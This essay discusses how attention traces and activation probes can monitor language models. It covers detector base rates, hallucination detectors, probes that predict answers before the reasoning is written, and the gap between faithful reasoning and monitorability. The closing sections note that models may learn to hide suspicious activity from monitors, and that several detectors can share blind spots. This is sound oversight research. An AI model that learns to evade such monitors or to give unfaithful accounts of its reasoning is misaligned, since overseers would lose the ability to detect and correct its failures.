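Some failures change how a model divides its attention. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) examined models that reflect for too long or get stuck repeating themselves. In runs that fell into a loop, attention moved progressively towards the text the model had just generated. An operator could use this shift to choose which runs to stop early or give to a person to read. But attention also moved towards generated text as healthy runs went on, so the operator would have to decide how large a shift counts as a warning. A program that searches for repeated phrases could find many loops without attention weights,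 so the trace is useful here only if it gives an earlier or more reliable warning.

Most warnings are false when bad runs are rare, even if the detector is good. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of the bad runs but also flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 runs, we would expect:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
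| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged runs, or about 1.8%, are bad. A flag is 18 times as likely for a bad run as for a good one, but the odds that a run was bad were only 1 to 999 before the flag. Poldrack made the same calculation for brain imaging.

If a person needs ten minutes to check a run, checking all the flagged runs takes about 850 hours and finds 90 bad ones. Checking the same number of runs at random would find about five. The detector is therefore well worth using to choose which runs to read, but an operator who punished users or retrained the model based on a flag alone would be wrong 98% of the time. For half of the flagged runs to be bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% while the detector still caught 90% of bad runs.

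The same detector's flags are much more reliable when faults are common. If one run in ten were bad, two thirds of the flags would be correct. Attention-based detectors are therefore better suited to frequent problems, such as answers that go beyond the supplied documents, than to rare ones, such as deliberate sabotage.

### Suggesting what to test

An auditor can use attention to find parts of a long text that may have mattered. In Bogdan and colleagues' study of mathematical reasoning, measuring one sentence's effect took 200 new continuations, so testing all 144 sentences of a typical solution would take 28,800. Testing only the 10% of sentences that received the most attention would take about 2,900.

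The auditor would save 90% of the work but, if attention correlated with effect as weakly as in that study, would miss about four in five of the sentences that mattered most. This may be a worthwhile way to find an influential sentence, but it can't show that no other sentence had a large effect.

A hypothesis about a model's reasoning that is based on attention traces still needs testing. *H²R* (2026) gave a model hints for the intermediate steps of mathematics problems and measured how it divided its attention among the parts of the prompt. As the hints became more informative, the share of attention on the problem statement fell from 0.65 to 0.25, and the model attended to whichever hints the prompt contained. *H²R* calls this mechanistic evidence that the model integrates the hints into its reasoning.

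The model may well have used the hints, but any added text that attracts attention leaves less for the rest, so the same pattern would appear if the model read the hints and then solved the problem without them. To distinguish the two cases, one could replace a correct hint with a wrong one and check whether the model's working follows it.

### Checking a model's account of what it consulted

A model might write that it refused the drug because of the potassium result. A trace can refute this if it shows that the result entered the text only after the model had answered. This will be rare in a hospital, where the model normally receives the record before it answers, but may be more common with agents that open files and run searches as they work. An agent might claim to have based a decision on a file it had not yet opened.

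Low attention is weaker evidence against a model's account. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) compared what models wrote about images with where they attended. In some failures, the models hardly attended to the regions with the relevant differences and seemed to guess or rely on what usually appears in text. In others, they attended to the right region but described it wrongly. A heat map might have raised doubts about the first kind of answer, but it would have made the second kind look better supported than it was.

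Even in the first kind of case, low attention to a region does not prove that the model failed to use it, because the information may have travelled through other positions. An auditor could make fewer false accusations by first collecting runs in which changing the potassium value is known to change the answer. If the attention weight on that value in a disputed run is far below its usual range in those runs, the model's account deserves a closer look.

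For a single disputed run, however, changing 6.8 to 4.2 and rerunning the model is simpler. Attention traces save effort mainly when an auditor has thousands of accounts to check, or when a model's account is too vague to show which item to change.

A trace helps even less when a model denies having relied on something. Suppose the model writes that it disregarded the doctor's remark, "I assume it's fine to start." Large attention weights on the remark show that the model had access to it, but it may have read the remark without letting it affect the answer.

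### Attention in a trained detector

Researchers can train a classifier on examples to recognize suspicious traces, without defining in advance what those traces look like. Volodichev and colleagues used this approach to detect answers that the supplied documents do not support. A separate model, called a proxy, reads the documents, the question and the finished answer. A simple classifier learns from the proxy's internal values to tell supported answers from unsupported ones.

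The experiments tested proxies of four sizes on three sets of questions. The table shows AUROC for the largest proxy, which has 8 billion parameters. The "internal vectors" come from one middle layer. The last row shows the best of nine language models that judged the answers by reading them.

| Input to the detector | RAGTruth QA | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven attention summaries from selected heads | 0.856 | 0.660 | 0.645 |
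| Largest amounts of attention received by any token, from all heads | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.803 |
| Internal vectors | 0.862 | 0.846 | 0.804 |
| Internal vectors and attention from all heads | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.824 |
| Best language model judge | 0.909 | 0.859 | 0.786 |

The choice of summary again made a large difference. On HaluBench, the seven summaries did much worse than the internal vectors, while the fuller attention summary did slightly better than the vectors. The fuller summary had a slight advantage in this comparison because it draws on every layer, while the internal vectors come from only one.

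Volodichev and colleagues report that adding attention features significantly improved the detector's F1 score in 6 of 12 combinations of proxy and question set, and never significantly lowered it. In two of the six, the improvement was only over a detector that used the proxy's output probabilities. When a detector already had both these probabilities and the internal vectors, the seven attention summaries brought no significant gain. Attention therefore adds some information, but much of it overlaps with other signals.

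These detectors can fail badly on unfamiliar material. Volodichev and colleagues tested five published attention-based detectors on HaluBench's six sources, which include medical and financial questions. Some of the detectors use labelled examples to choose which heads or layers to read. A version of one such detector, Lookback Lens, scored 0.88 on RAGTruth questions when its heads were chosen using examples from the same source. When they were chosen using questions about Covid-19, it scored 0.31, so it tended to rate unsupported answers as less suspicious than supported ones. Another detector, INTRYGUE, kept most of its accuracy when applied to a different source from the one it was trained on, but it scored only 0.38 to 0.41 on one source regardless of its training source. No method scored above 0.53 on the financial questions.

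A detector may also learn something its designers did not intend. Before Volodichev and colleagues filtered HaluBench, a basic classifier given only the words of the answer scored 0.84, although it could not check them against the documents. The unsupported answers evidently had a recognisable style. A classifier trained on attention could learn to detect the same style, and it would then fail on unsupported answers written in a different one.

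### Attention and activation probes

The main alternative to attention as an internal signal that takes little compute is the activation probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors (activations). *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96 for simple probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. These figures come from the best-performing layer for each model and dataset, and an operator would have to identify that layer in advance.

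An AUROC of 0.96 is not enough to solve the base-rate problem. If the scores of good and bad runs follow normal distributions with the same spread, the detector in the example, which catches 90% of bad runs and falsely flags 5% of good ones, has an AUROC of about 0.98. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 would have to flag more than a tenth of good runs to catch 90% of bad ones. If 1 run in 1,000 is bad, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

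Probes can reveal things about a chain of thought that its text does not show. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose, using only its activations up to some point in its reasoning. They compared the probes with another language model that read the text up to the same point and reported whether the text indicated an answer. They call their classifiers "attention probes" because each one learns its own weight for each position, but the probes do not read the model's attention weights.

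On MMLU, the probes could often identify DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer before the model had written any reasoning. In 215 of 522 chains of thought (41%), the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. In one of these, the model wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and went through all the options three times, while the probe's confidence barely changed. The language model that read the text could identify the answer only later.

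On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose at nearly the same rate as the reader's. The reasoning on these harder questions seems to have contributed to the answer, whereas much of the reasoning on the easier questions came after the model had effectively settled on an answer.

A probe can only show that the answer is predictable from the activations, not that the model has finished deciding. Boppana and colleagues partly addressed this by interrupting the model and making it answer at once, which also recovered many of the final answers early on MMLU. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. But some answers did change, as in a question about Python code where both the probe and the text favoured one option until the model noticed that the question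 concerned a newer version of the language.

Activations are a more natural place than attention weights to look for an answer the model has not yet written, because they contain the information that heads gathered, while the weights record only where it came from. Attention might still reveal the answer, for example if some heads consistently attend to the option the model will choose, as the "correct answer" heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Boppana and colleagues did not test how early the model's own attention weights would reveal its choice.

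### Monitoring without explaining

A detector can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. The imaginary highlighter that Jacovi and Goldberg described, which marks random punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would be excellent for detecting errors but wouldn't explain them. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often use evidence of faithfulness to support claims about monitorability, or the reverse. They call a reasoning step faithful if it reflects the computation behind the output. They call a behaviour monitorable if a particular monitor detects it better than a baseline on new cases, so monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model.

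In their first study, Li and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code. They found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a vulnerability. Removing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is suggestive evidence that the written step reflected something the model used.

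A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but its judgement matched the human label only 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Across the three models that Li and colleagues studied, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. It accepted one which claimed that hidden null characters would make a program write past the end of its memory, although this can't happen because all the functions involved stop at the same character. Someone who saw only that the jury had failed might have wrongly blamed unfaithful reasoning for the jury's mistakes.

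The second study found the reverse. Telling the model that an expert endorsed a wrong option changed many of its answers, and a monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases into changed and unchanged. A rule that looked only at the final answer would have done equally well, so the monitor's success is no evidence about whether the reasoning was faithful. The researchers also could not find a compact part of the model responsible for the change. An initial scan seemed to find promising places, but the effect disappeared on questions that had not been used to select them. An auditor who tests a hypothesis from attention traces on the same runs that suggested it risks being misled in the same way.

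Li and colleagues propose that every claim about oversight should come with a "licensing statement" that labels each step from evidence to conclusion as supported, unsupported or assumed. Suppose a hospital's attention-based detector finds a model's wrong medication advice better than a baseline does on new patient records. That result would support using the detector to decide which advice a pharmacist should check. It wouldn't support showing the pharmacist the most highly weighted words as the model's reasons, because nobody has tested that step.

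### Who can see the trace

Li and colleagues sort the evidence available to overseers into four levels of access. The innermost level includes attention weights and activations. The second is the raw chain of thought, the third is a summary or filtered version of it, and the fourth is the explanation shown to users. Each step away from the computation can remove information that a monitor needs, such as signs of hesitation, or add a false impression of coherence.

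Anyone with suitable hardware can record attention in a model whose weights are public. For closed models, only the developer can do so unless it gives others access. Outside evaluators have had more access than ordinary users. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it also received non-public information, such as how the companies used the models internally. However, raw chains of thought are less direct evidence of a model's computation than attention traces.

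People who cannot access the original model's attention weights can use a proxy model, as Volodichev and colleagues did, because it needs only the documents and the answer. But the resulting attention weights show how the proxy processed the answer, not how the original model produced it. A proxy can therefore help a hospital find advice that the patient's record does not support, but it cannot show whether the original model had access to the potassium value, used it, or compared it with the normal range.

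### Several weak signals

Imperfect detectors are much more useful together if they make different mistakes. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the one in the base-rate example, and its errors are independent of the first one's. Out of 100,000 runs, both would flag about 81 of the 100 bad runs but only about 250 of the good ones. About 24% of the runs flagged by both would be bad, up from 1.8% with one detector, and a person would have 331 runs to read instead of 5,085. If the two detectors always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing.

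*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) compared attention-based scores with semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ. The attention-based scores did better on intrinsic hallucinations, which are usually defined as answers that contradict the supplied text. Semantic entropy did well on extrinsic hallucinations, where the model adds claims that the text does not support. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) found that a detector of unfaithful reasoning worked best when it combined three kinds of features from inside the model.

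Internal signals can also distinguish cases that behavioural tests cannot. *SIFT* (2026) points out that different cases can respond identically to every intervention on the text, so no detector that relies on behaviour alone can tell them apart. A detector that reads internal vectors might still detect, for example, that the model had settled on its answer before it started to reason.

Treating the absence of a flag as assurance is riskier. In the base-rate example, an unflagged run has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being bad, provided the detector still catches 90% of bad runs. That rate must come from tests on known bad runs, and it may be much lower for a new kind of failure, as it was when detectors were applied to unfamiliar questions. Barez and colleagues warn that models may also learn to hide suspicious activity from a monitor. Training that rewards a model for avoiding flags would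 make this more likely. Detectors that share a blind spot could then all miss the same runs, and their agreement would look like strong evidence of safety.

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no circuit for deception, though one could be in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state how much they examined and limit their conclusions to that part. An operator who relies on attention traces would have to add that the traces leave out the feed-forward blocks and that the detector read only a summary of the rest.
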